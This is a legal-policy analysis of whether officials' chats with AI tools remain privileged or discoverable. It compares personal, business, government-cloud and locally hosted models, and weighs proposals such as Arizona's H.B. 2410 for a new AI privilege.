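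Agencies can negotiate better terms but must put them in the order form, which overrides the rest of the agreement. Terms in an agency's own purchase order have no effect. In Bloomberg Government, the Milbank lawyers recommend a signed data processing agreement, a ban on training, an express promise of confidentiality, zero data retention and a duty to report legal demands. The GSA-approved agreement covers most of this list but does not itself include zero data retention. An agency could also ask for a fixed number of days to object before the provider answers a legal demand.

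A product's name is a poor guide to its terms. The Milbank lawyers warn that some products sold for professional use, including ChatGPT Pro and Google's Gemini Enterprise Starter, can fall under consumer policies. OpenAI (2026) lists ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu among the products whose data it does not train on by default. The list omits Pro, which the House has approved for its staff. OpenAI also lists Enterprise and Edu, but not Business, as products whose customers control how long it keeps their data. An agency may have to prove quickly which terms applied to an account, so it should keep the signed agreement and a record of who has which account.

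These terms help the agency most on confidentiality. In *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling*, the law firm Venable agrees with the Milbank lawyers that a court could rule differently than in Heppner if a lawyer used an enterprise tool, though no American court seems to have decided that question for attorney-client privilege. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* describes the company as processing data on the customer's behalf, which makes OpenAI look more like a records-storage firm than an outsider. That description also helps a litigant show that the agency controls the chats and has to search them.

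The ban on training should also help keep the chats within the Stored Communications Act. OpenAI still uses chats to detect abuse, and an opponent could argue that this weakens the Act's protection. But email companies scan messages for spam and malware, and courts have not usually thought that this removes it.

A contract binds only its parties, so it cannot make an unprivileged chat privileged or stop a prosecutor, a committee or an opposing litigant from demanding it. OpenAI promises only to try to notify the agency before complying with a legal demand, so a search warrant works about as well against a business account as against a personal one. The main difference is that the agency should hear about the warrant, unless a judge has forbidden OpenAI to disclose it.

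### A court that allowed only closed tools

Judges have begun to include similar terms in their orders. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, people living near a chemical plant in Kansas City, Kansas, are suing its past and present owners over its emissions. The federal court had already barred the parties from putting confidential documents into an AI tool unless it ran in a secure environment, did not train outside models on the documents, and deleted them when the case ended. A party that wanted to use a tool also had to tell the others first, so they could object. The defendants then asked the court to extend these conditions to every document exchanged in the case, confidential or not.

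Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell agreed on March 25, 2026. She accepted that nobody could practically retrieve or delete a document from an open tool that kept learning from what users gave it, so a party that produced a privileged document by mistake could not get it back once the other side had uploaded it. She also gave weight to the fact that the defendants were chemical companies, in a sector the government treats as critical infrastructure, and to European privacy law, which covers two of them. She thought companies would produce more documents if they did not fear that the documents would end up in a public chatbot.

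The plaintiffs objected that the same order let them post the documents on a website, which seemed no safer than using a chatbot. Mitchell rejected the comparison because open tools can gather information on a much larger scale and expose it to new security risks. This part of her reasoning is weak, since AI companies can also collect and train on whatever people post online. She had no expert evidence about how the tools worked, and her description of them is too simple for a consumer account with training turned off. Such an account may still fail her test because of its security or deletion terms.

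Mitchell limited her findings in Jeffries to the risks in that case, and her order is about handling documents. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* (2026) says that Mitchell in Jeffries and Dominguez Braswell in Morgan v. V2X left open the harder questions of privilege and waiver. Jeffries still helps agencies with business accounts, because Mitchell was comfortable with an outside company processing a party's confidential documents under the right contract. It would be awkward for another judge to hold that the same contract failed to keep a lawyer's memo confidential.

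However, these terms cost money. Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* notes that Dominguez Braswell knew her similar conditions in Morgan would rule out most free or cheap tools, which could disadvantage people without lawyers. Small towns and school districts could have the same problem.

### Government cloud and zero data retention

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the US government's security review for cloud services. Assessors test a service at one of three levels: low, moderate or high. The controls are stricter at higher levels, where a breach could do more harm. Agencies can then rely on the result. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service received authorization at the high level in 2024, and Claude on Amazon's government cloud followed in 2025.

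FedRAMP authorisation is good evidence that an agency took care with the memo, but whether the provider may train on the memo and how it must respond to a subpoena depend on the contract. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies that their AI contracts should permanently bar vendors from training publicly or commercially available models on non-public government data without explicit consent. The Senate memo's assurances about Copilot Chat concern where the data is stored, not who can demand it.

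Zero data retention reduces what a legal demand can obtain, because OpenAI leaves the content of approved API customers out of its 30-day abuse-monitoring logs. But the setting does not cover every feature. If the agency's software sends the memo's text along with the request to shorten it, OpenAI should not keep a copy after it answers. If the software first uploads the memo as a stored file, or keeps the conversation on OpenAI's servers, the copy stays there until somebody deletes it, even with zero data retention on. The deputy cannot tell from the chat window which of these is happening.

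Smaller gaps remain. OpenAI may keep encrypted traces of the model's calculations on the machine for up to 24 hours to answer similar requests faster. Outside tools connected to the model have their own retention rules. OpenAI also scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected images for people to review, because it has a legal duty to report them. That exception could matter a great deal to a prosecutor's office that wants help with an abuse case.

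OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from an individual customer for particular models after written notice. In one version, it keeps content in encrypted logs that nobody reviews unless the law requires it. In the other, used only to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that its software has flagged. Anthropic already restricts zero data retention for its strongest models, so an agency that relies on it should check the terms again when changing models.

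OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains why AI companies want to keep more customer data. Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, for example when someone repeatedly tests a model's safeguards. OpenAI has developed a system that can automatically check related requests together while the customer stores the text on its own servers. In another version, OpenAI stores the text under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of any suspected misuse, but not what the customer wrote.

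If the provider has kept no chats, a warrant for past ones will produce nothing. To capture future prompts, prosecutors would probably need a wiretap order, which is harder to get. Zero data retention also strengthens a privilege claim, but the provider's servers still process a memo for a few seconds, and a judge who thinks that giving text to any provider is disclosure could rule that this counts. Records law may also require the agency to keep its own copy, which anyone entitled to it can still request.

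### A model on the agency's own hardware

The deputy could instead use an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) describes how the common tools run such models. The user downloads a file of weights, usually a version that stores each number less precisely, which saves memory but loses some quality. A program called an inference engine then loads the file and produces the answer. Most local tools use the same open-source engine, llama.cpp. Ollama runs it as a small server that other software can use, and LM Studio adds a chat window. Once the file is on the deputy's machine, the model can shorten the memo without a network connection.

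If an agency runs the model itself, an opponent has no provider's privacy policy to quote and no company to subpoena, and prosecutors cannot get the logs through a warrant that the agency never hears about. Someone who wants the memo has to ask the agency or search its premises. Rakoff's footnote about waiver would not apply, because nobody outside the agency received anything. For the deliberative process privilege, the agency would not need the consultant corollary to show that a draft stayed inside government. If a contractor runs the model, the agency again needs a contract that requires the contractor to keep the material confidential.

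Hosting a model locally does not solve the other problem in Heppner, because a local model, like Claude, is not a lawyer. If a programme manager asks it whether the agency may cancel a contract, the agency can at best argue that the chat was notes for briefing a lawyer.

An agency that runs its own model must also do the security work that a provider would otherwise do. For instance, one of Ollama's settings can open the server to a public network, so a careless change could expose every request to strangers.

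### What local software leaves behind

Murtuza tested how much an investigator could recover from Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp. He installed each on clean copies of Windows and Linux, ran the same ten prompts, shut the machines down normally, and compared the disks with copies he had made beforehand.

LM Studio kept the most data. Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and answers, with the times and the name of the model. Ollama saved every prompt typed at its command line in a plain text file, but not the answers or the prompts that came from other programs. With llama.cpp, he found prompts that he had included in the command that started the program, because the operating system keeps a history of commands. He recovered nothing from the disk when he chatted with the model interactively. An investigator might have to copy the computer's memory while the program is still running to recover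 those chats.

LM Studio's files are a particular problem for the deputy. When a user asks it questions about a document, the program stores text extracted from it in a separate folder, along with a copy of the file. Murtuza found that these copies can survive after the user deletes the original or the chat. The deputy could delete every visible version of the memo and still leave a copy on the laptop. An agency that searches only its document system might then wrongly tell a court that no other copies exist.

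His study covered single computers with default settings, using versions from August 2025. It assumed that the investigator had full access and that the disk was unencrypted. It did not cover shared servers, which a large agency would be more likely to use and which may keep much fuller logs because administrators choose what to record. Disk encryption would protect against theft but not against a court order, since the agency can unlock its own machines.

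Local records are therefore as open to discovery and public-records requests as any others the agency holds. Choosing llama.cpp because it leaves few traces would be a bad way to avoid disclosure, since the agency may have a duty to keep chats that influenced a decision. Once the agency expects a lawsuit, a court can also punish it for failing to preserve relevant chats.

### Costs and weaker models

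Small local models are cheap to run. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. The smaller runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes, which costs very roughly $30,000. The biggest open-weight models need far more memory. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, takes up about 700 gigabytes at its published precision, so a server that runs it well is likely to cost several hundred thousand dollars. The agency must also pay for power and maintenance staff. That expense is hard to justify when hosted models are so cheap.

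The best open-weight models are also some months behind the best hosted ones. This hardly matters for shortening a memo, but it could matter a lot if the deputy wants the model to find contradictions in 4,000 emails, where missing one could lose the case. The strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and some agencies will not accept them. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, mainly because its app sends data to China. A local copy sends no data out, but an agency might still distrust its answers about Taiwan.

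Google also sells a version of Gemini that runs on customers' own servers, with or without an internet connection. Agencies that use it give up less quality, but smaller ones probably can't afford it. Weak local tools also put privilege at risk, because if staff find the approved model much worse than ChatGPT, some will go back to their personal accounts, where a privileged memo is least safe.

### Confidential computing

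Confidential computing is meant to give a hosted model some of the privacy of a local one. Normally a server must hold text in readable form while processing it, so whoever runs the machine could read it. With confidential computing, the processor encrypts a protected area of memory with keys that never leave the chip, so the operating system and the cloud company's administrators can access only encrypted data. Intel and AMD make processors that do this, and Nvidia has offered it on its AI chips since the H100.

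Before the deputy's memo is sent, the server's chip would produce a signed description of the software it has loaded. The agency's computer would check this against the version it has approved, a step called attestation. If they match, the computer would encrypt the memo so that only the protected area can open it. The model would shorten the memo there and send the result back encrypted.

If the system works, a warrant served on the cloud company would produce nothing readable. The government could ask a court to make the company change the software, as it did with Apple over a locked iPhone in 2016. But changed software should fail attestation, so the agency's computer would not send the next memo. Customer-held encryption keys, which OpenAI offers for business accounts, protect less because they cover stored data, but the servers still have to read the text while they answer.

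Confidential computing is vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secrets from protected areas on Intel and AMD machines with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the cloud company always has. Chipmakers generally do not promise to defend against physical attacks. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a curious employee or a routine subpoena than against a host determined to read the data.

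No court seems to have ruled on whether confidential computing preserves privilege. A judge should find it hard to say that an agency disclosed a memo to a company that could not read it. Until a court rules, it is safer to combine confidential computing with a contract that bans training on the agency's data and promises confidentiality.

### The memo in four places

The table assumes the memo was privileged to begin with. In Washington, D.C., and some other places, a federal grand jury could get the advice from the agency no matter which tool the deputy used.

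| Who wants the memo | Personal account | Business account | Government cloud, zero data retention | Agency's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litigant asking the agency | Agency can claim privilege, but faces its hardest fight over waiver | Privilege should hold if the contract bans training and limits disclosure | Privilege claim is stronger still | No disclosure to argue about, but the agency must search local histories |
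| Litigant with a subpoena to the provider | Unclear whether the Stored Communications Act blocks it | The Act probably blocks it, and the agency can object if it gets notice | Provider should have little or nothing to produce | No provider to ask |
| Prosecutor with a warrant | Provider hands over the chat, and the agency may never know | Provider hands over the chat, and warns the agency unless a judge forbids it | Provider should have little or nothing, so agents must go to the agency | Agents must go to the agency |
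| Congressional committee | Can ask the official, the agency or the provider, and may reject the privilege | Can ask the agency or the provider, and may reject the privilege | Has to ask the agency, and may reject the privilege | Has to ask the agency, and may reject the privilege |
| Public-records requester | Agency may have to get the chat from the official, then claim an exemption | Agency searches its own logs and claims an exemption | Agency searches whatever copy it kept and claims an exemption | Agency searches its server or laptops and claims an exemption |
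| Foreign authority | May be able to demand the chat from the provider under its own law or a treaty | Same, though the provider should try to warn the agency | Provider should have little or nothing to produce | Would have to ask the US government |

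## Should the law create a privilege for AI interactions?

The law probably should not create an AI privilege for government business. Most people who propose one have in mind private users who tell chatbots about their health, relationships or legal trouble. An agency needs a new privilege less because it already has lawyers and several privileges of its own, and the public has more reason to object. The main thing officials lack is assurance that an existing privilege will survive when they send the text to a provider, and a legislature could give them that with a much smaller change.

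### Altman's proposal

Sam Altman raised the idea of an AI privilege in 2024, while promoting a health-coaching venture with Arianna Huffington. According to Business Insider, he told The Atlantic that society might "decide there's some version of AI privilege". On June 5, 2025, about three weeks after the court in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats, he wrote in a post that Roth and Wexler quote that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a ...". Business Today's *Not covered under legal privilege* (2025) reports that in July he warned on a podcast that a lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce users' most sensitive conversations. In September he told Tucker Carlson that he had been pushing for an AI privilege in Washington, according to Newsio's *Why is Sam Altman losing sleep?* (2025).

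In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) wrote that conversations with AI need "the same level of protection" as those with doctors and lawyers, and that OpenAI was advocating for this with policymakers. Under the exceptions he described, automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and staff might review chats that revealed a threat to life, a plan to harm others or a possible large cyberattack.

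OpenAI does not seem to have published a draft law on AI privilege. On June 3, it set out priorities for lawmakers that include frontier safety, children, deepfakes and energy but not AI privilege, though the company says the list is not exhaustive (OpenAI, 2026). It was still engaged with the subject that spring, when one of its data protection officers debated AI privilege with privacy experts, as Newman (2026) reports in *'AI privilege' debate looms large as chatbots are entrusted with users' secrets*. Newman links the growing debate partly to a school shooting in Canada, after which AI companies faced pressure to disclose more.

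A privilege would also help OpenAI, which has had to hand the publishers millions of its users' chats. The law professor Peter Swire told Quartz, in *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch*, that companies always prefer rules that shield them from liability. OpenAI's interest does not make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to ask what the provider would give up in return. *AI Privilege*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that it is hard to justify keeping chats from courts while the AI company can examine them for training or advertising. It suggests that a credible privilege might have to bar providers from reading protected chats, by law or by technical design.

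### Arizona's one-sentence bill

Arizona came closer to passing a law. Alexander Kolodin, a lawyer and Republican state representative, introduced a bill in January 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. In its single operative sentence, Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2410* (2026) would make a person's communication with an artificial intelligence privileged if the person would have been entitled to privilege had they sought the advice from "a human professional".

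The Arizona House passed H.B. 2410 by 53 votes to 4 on February 23 (Arizona State Senate, *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410*, 2026). The Senate's judiciary committee held the bill on March 11 without voting, and it died when the session ended in June (BillTrack50, 2026).

*Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace* (Sievers, 2026) reports Kolodin's reasons. He told a House committee that people get the best medical or legal advice only if they can have "a full and frank conversation", including about things they did wrong. He also thought that a part-time legislature was badly placed to regulate something that changes as fast as AI, and that the bill would let the courts develop the law.

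Suppose the programme manager from earlier sections works in Arizona and asks a chatbot, before speaking to any lawyer, whether the agency may cancel a contract. In Heppner, the absence of a lawyer was enough to defeat the privilege claim. Kolodin's bill would privilege the chat if the manager could have asked the agency's counsel the same question in confidence. Arizona's attorney-client statute already covers lawyers for government bodies, so the agency would have a good argument for privilege. An opponent might reply that the bill protects a "person", a word that Arizona's general definitions extend to companies and associations but to governments only for limited purposes.

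The manager's draft policy on cancelling contracts would be less likely to be protected. Arizona already protects conversations with lawyers, doctors, clergy and behavioural health professionals, according to the Senate's fact sheet. An official who wants comments on a draft usually asks a colleague who belongs to none of these professions. The agency could claim that it would have sent the draft to its lawyers, since they look at most drafts, but a court that accepted this would be treating much ordinary policy work as legal advice.

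The bill does not identify who holds the privilege. If it belonged to whoever typed the prompt, an official under investigation could try to withhold chats about agency business from the agency. The bill also does not define artificial intelligence, so courts would have to decide whether the privilege covered a search engine's AI summary or a grammar checker.

The Arizona proposal also has no waiver rule and no exception for crime or fraud, although the comparison with a human professional may supply the exception. A client who asks a lawyer for help with a fraud has no privilege, so a user who asks Claude for the same help should have none either. The comparison is less useful on confidentiality. A client's conversation with a lawyer in front of strangers is usually not privileged, so Arizona's courts would have had to decide whether to treat a chatbot conversation as private or apply the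 chatbot's privacy policy. A judge who agreed with Rakoff could apply the policy and find, as in Heppner, that the conversation was not confidential.

The International Center for Law & Economics lists other matters that a statute would need to settle, including mixed-purpose chats, stored memories, records of what AI agents did, and whether a provider may or must assert the privilege for its user. Kolodin would have left all of this to judges. That would avoid tying the statute to today's technology, but for some years nobody would know in advance which chats were privileged, so the privilege could hardly encourage people to speak more frankly.

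### Candour and the cost of advice

The historian Nils Gilman argues that privileges protect relationships that depend on candour, and that people censor themselves without an assurance of privacy. DT Next's *Chatbot confessions*, a reprint of a New York Times opinion article, calls for an "AI interaction privilege" on the same grounds. It accepts that some evidence would be lost, and its reasoning would allow disclosure of imminent threats and plans for crimes.

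Simple Justice's *Chatbot, The Snitch* (2025), a post on a criminal defence lawyer's blog, calls Gilman's argument optimistic because people tell their neighbours all sorts of things without a privilege. Experience so far supports the sceptics. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots without a privilege, and city employees in Washington State typed candid remarks into ChatGPT that their employers later released. But those employees may not have realised that reporters could ask for the logs, and users may become more careful as more chats are used in court.

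The cost of legal help is a better argument for a privilege. According to Roth and Wexler, overloaded public defenders in San Francisco have risked jail for contempt rather than take more cases, and some people accused of minor crimes have no lawyer at all. Curl and Kshirsagar put the price of a legal interpreter at $50 to $150 an hour and of a forensic accountant at $300 to $500. A client who can't afford such help and uses a chatbot instead may lose the privilege that a paying client keeps.

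Few agencies lack access to a lawyer. Federal departments and state governments have their own legal offices, and their lawyers can direct the use of a model. A small town that shares a part-time attorney has a better case for a new privilege, as does a state legislator with no staff. Even for private clients, Roth and Wexler want courts to apply the existing necessity test first, and they want courts or legislatures to make any change openly.

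### Robbins's case against

In *Against an AI Privilege* (November 2025), the law professor Ira Robbins argues that chats with AI have none of the four elements he finds in the recognised privileges: a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty of confidentiality on the person who hears the secret, a protected purpose, and a public interest that outweighs the lost evidence. A lawyer who betrays a client can lose the licence to practise, whereas a provider can rewrite its terms of service. In his view the law protects relationships rather than functions, so a model that gives legal advice creates no privilege, just as a calculator creates none by doing an accountant's sums. Rakoff drew on the essay in Heppner three months after it was published.

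Robbins also worries that, in practice, litigants could hide damaging material by passing it through a chatbot, courts would have to sort out the purpose of billions of mixed conversations, and providers could promise secrecy without building safeguards. He would rather have legislatures limit what providers keep and use, require independent audits, and let judges control access in serious cases.

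His first objection is weaker than it looks. Spouses have a privilege even though no licensing board can discipline them. The deliberative process, presidential and legislative privileges protect how officials reach decisions, so they do not depend on a professional's duty to a client either. The lack of a fiduciary duty is therefore a good reason not to treat Claude as a lawyer, but it does not settle whether an official's unfinished thinking deserves protection.

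The objection that a privilege would hide evidence is harder to answer. Suppose an official pastes a report of a safety problem into a chatbot and asks how serious the problem is, and an accident follows. The report would still be available from the agency's files, but a privilege could hide the question, which may be the only proof that the official had read the report before the accident.

Swire told Quartz that he would consider a privilege for a chatbot that clearly announces it is acting as a doctor or lawyer, but not for every conversation. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought that protection might extend to vetted models supervised by licensed professionals. Either version would do little for policy staff, and some legislators want to discourage chatbots that act as professionals altogether. PPC Land's *New York's chatbot liability bill reaches Senate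 floor, threatening AI providers* (2026) describes a state bill, on the Senate's calendar in February 2026, that would make operators liable when their chatbots imitate licensed professionals.

### How federal courts recognise a new privilege

Federal courts can recognise a new privilege without a statute. In the 1970s Congress rejected a proposed list of specific privileges and adopted Federal Rule of Evidence 501 instead. The rule leaves privilege to the common law, which judges interpret "in the light of reason and experience", unless the Constitution, a statute or a Supreme Court rule provides otherwise. State privilege law applies in federal court only in civil cases, and only to claims and defences that state law governs. In federal court, the Arizona bill could therefore have protected a chat in a dispute over a state contract, but not in a federal prosecution or civil rights suit.

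The Supreme Court used Rule 501 to recognise a psychotherapist privilege in Jaffee v. Redmond (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Hoffman Estates, Illinois, had shot and killed Ricky Allen while on duty. His family sued and demanded the notes of about 50 counselling sessions she had attended afterwards with a social worker. The trial judge ordered Redmond's side to produce the notes and, when they refused, told the jurors that they could presume the contents were unfavourable to her. The jury awarded the family $545,000. The Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the notes were privileged.

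The majority recognized the psychotherapist privilege for reasons that would also have to hold for an AI privilege. Therapy depends on trust, and the public benefits when people get treatment. Courts lose little evidence, because patients who expected disclosure would mostly not make damaging statements. All 50 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some form of the privilege. The Court also refused to let judges weigh the need for evidence in each case, because patients have to know beforehand whether a conversation is protected.

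The case for an AI privilege is weak on most of these points. No state is known to have enacted one, and the closest known step is the Arizona House's vote. Robbins adds that no research comparable to the clinical evidence in Jaffee links secrecy to better results from AI. People already type damaging things into chatbots without a privilege, so creating one would deprive courts of evidence that now exists. Justice Antonin Scalia anticipated part of this difficulty in his Jaffee dissent when he observed that many people get more comfort from their mothers than from a therapist, yet the law has no mother-child privilege.

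In 1998, the D.C. Circuit rejected a government request for a new privilege under this approach. The independent counsel investigating President Clinton wanted testimony from the Secret Service officers who guarded him. The government argued for a "protective function" privilege, warning that Presidents would keep their guards at a distance if the guards might testify. The court found no support for the privilege in state law and doubted the prediction, since Presidents have strong reasons to stay close to their protection. Courts would likewise doubt an agency's claim that its staff would give up AI without a privilege, because the tools save them a great deal of work.

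Judges cannot create a privilege for AI interactions through the ordinary process for amending the rules of evidence, because a federal statute requires Congress to approve any rule that creates, abolishes or modifies a privilege. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the rulemakers' current AI project, a review of proposed Rule 707, which deals with machine-generated evidence rather than privilege.

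### Shielding government from the public

A privilege as strong as doctor-patient or attorney-client privilege would protect officials better than the deliberative process privilege, which did not shield the government in the humanities case. Under a broad reading of Altman's proposal, the question Justin Fox asked ChatGPT about each grant would have been protected. The scholars who sued might then have proved that the grants were terminated, but not how DOGE chose them.

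The effect on public records could be larger. FOIA exempts internal memos that a litigant could not routinely obtain, so a new federal privilege might create a new exemption even if Congress never voted on one. The Arizona Senate's fact sheet likewise describes privileged communications as "not subject to public disclosure without consent". An Arizona city might have used the bill to withhold legal questions that staff had typed into free AI accounts.

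Robbins thinks agencies should publish their policies on AI use, assess its effects and preserve audit trails for oversight, rather than rely on an AI privilege for secrecy.

Officials have private lives, however, and the Court protected what Redmond had told her counsellor even though she was a public employee and the family was suing over her conduct on duty. If legislators create an AI privilege, they could exclude government business but still cover officials' private matters, a distinction Kolodin's sentence did not make. An official's question about a divorce or a personal tax bill would qualify, but only the agency's existing privileges could protect a question about a government contract.

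### A rule that using a tool is not waiver

New York and California already have statutes that come close to what agencies need. Under New York's rule, which dates from the early years of commercial email, a privileged communication stays privileged even if it is sent electronically and the people needed to deliver it can read it. California's version also covers people who store the message. A legislature could extend such a rule to the companies that run AI models. The rule would protect only material that was privileged before it went into the prompt.

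The New York City Bar Association's 2026 task force report, *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege*, supports a similar result without a statute. Like Curl and Kshirsagar, it urges courts not to treat a standard privacy notice as decisive. It adds that nobody in Heppner briefed the judge on how models handle prompts, and that he may have confused the chat log with the trained model. The report concedes that the rules for cloud storage may not fit perfectly with a product whose purpose is to engage with the content. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2026), the report advises courts to ask whether the exchange with AI "actually created those risks" that the waiver rule is meant to address.

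Patti and other judges have already reached this result for work product. A statute would extend it to a lawyer's memo, where the case law is much less settled. A legislature would mainly have to decide whether to protect memos in personal accounts as well. It could limit the rule to providers that have promised not to train on the text and not to read it except for security reasons, which would give agencies a reason to buy accounts with those terms. But a junior employee who used the wrong account could still put the agency's legal advice at risk.

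The rule would not protect the manager who asks a chatbot about the contract before consulting a lawyer, since there is no privilege to preserve. This seems the right result for a public body, because the manager can ask the agency's lawyer instead.

### Amending the Stored Communications Act

Congress could instead settle whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, which courts have not clearly decided. An amendment could name hosted models as a protected service and apply even when the provider trains on users' chats. A vendor suing an agency could not then use a civil subpoena to get an official's prompts from OpenAI.

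The vendor would lose little in most cases, because the agency would still have to search its own logs and produce whatever was not privileged. The harder case is when an official used a personal account and deleted the chat, leaving the provider with the only copy. Congress could let a judge order the official to consent to the chat's release, much as the judge in Detroit made the city authorise the release of its pager messages. Prosecutors could still get a warrant, and an official's employer would get no new protection against a records request.

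Congress has struggled to pass even popular amendments to the Act. In 2016 the House voted 419–0 for the Email Privacy Act, which would have generally required a warrant for the contents of stored messages, but the Senate never passed it.

### Notice to the agency

A duty to notify the agency would address demands made to a provider without the agency's knowledge. A statute could model this duty on the short-lived notice rule for Senate offices and give agencies, say, 14 days to claim a privilege before the provider discloses anything. The agency would gain only a hearing, and the judge could still reject its claim.

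The notice duty would work best for business accounts, because a provider may not know that a personal account belongs to an official. Prosecutors would object that notice could warn the people they are investigating, particularly if those people run the agency. The statute could direct the notice to an inspector general or an independent lawyer, who would have to keep it secret from everyone else. If that were still too risky, a judge could postpone the notice but have a neutral lawyer remove privileged chats before the investigators read the rest.

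The House has supported limits on secret demands before. In June 2022 it passed the NDO Fairness Act, which would have made judges justify gag orders on providers in writing and limited how long the orders lasted. The Senate did not pass that bill either.
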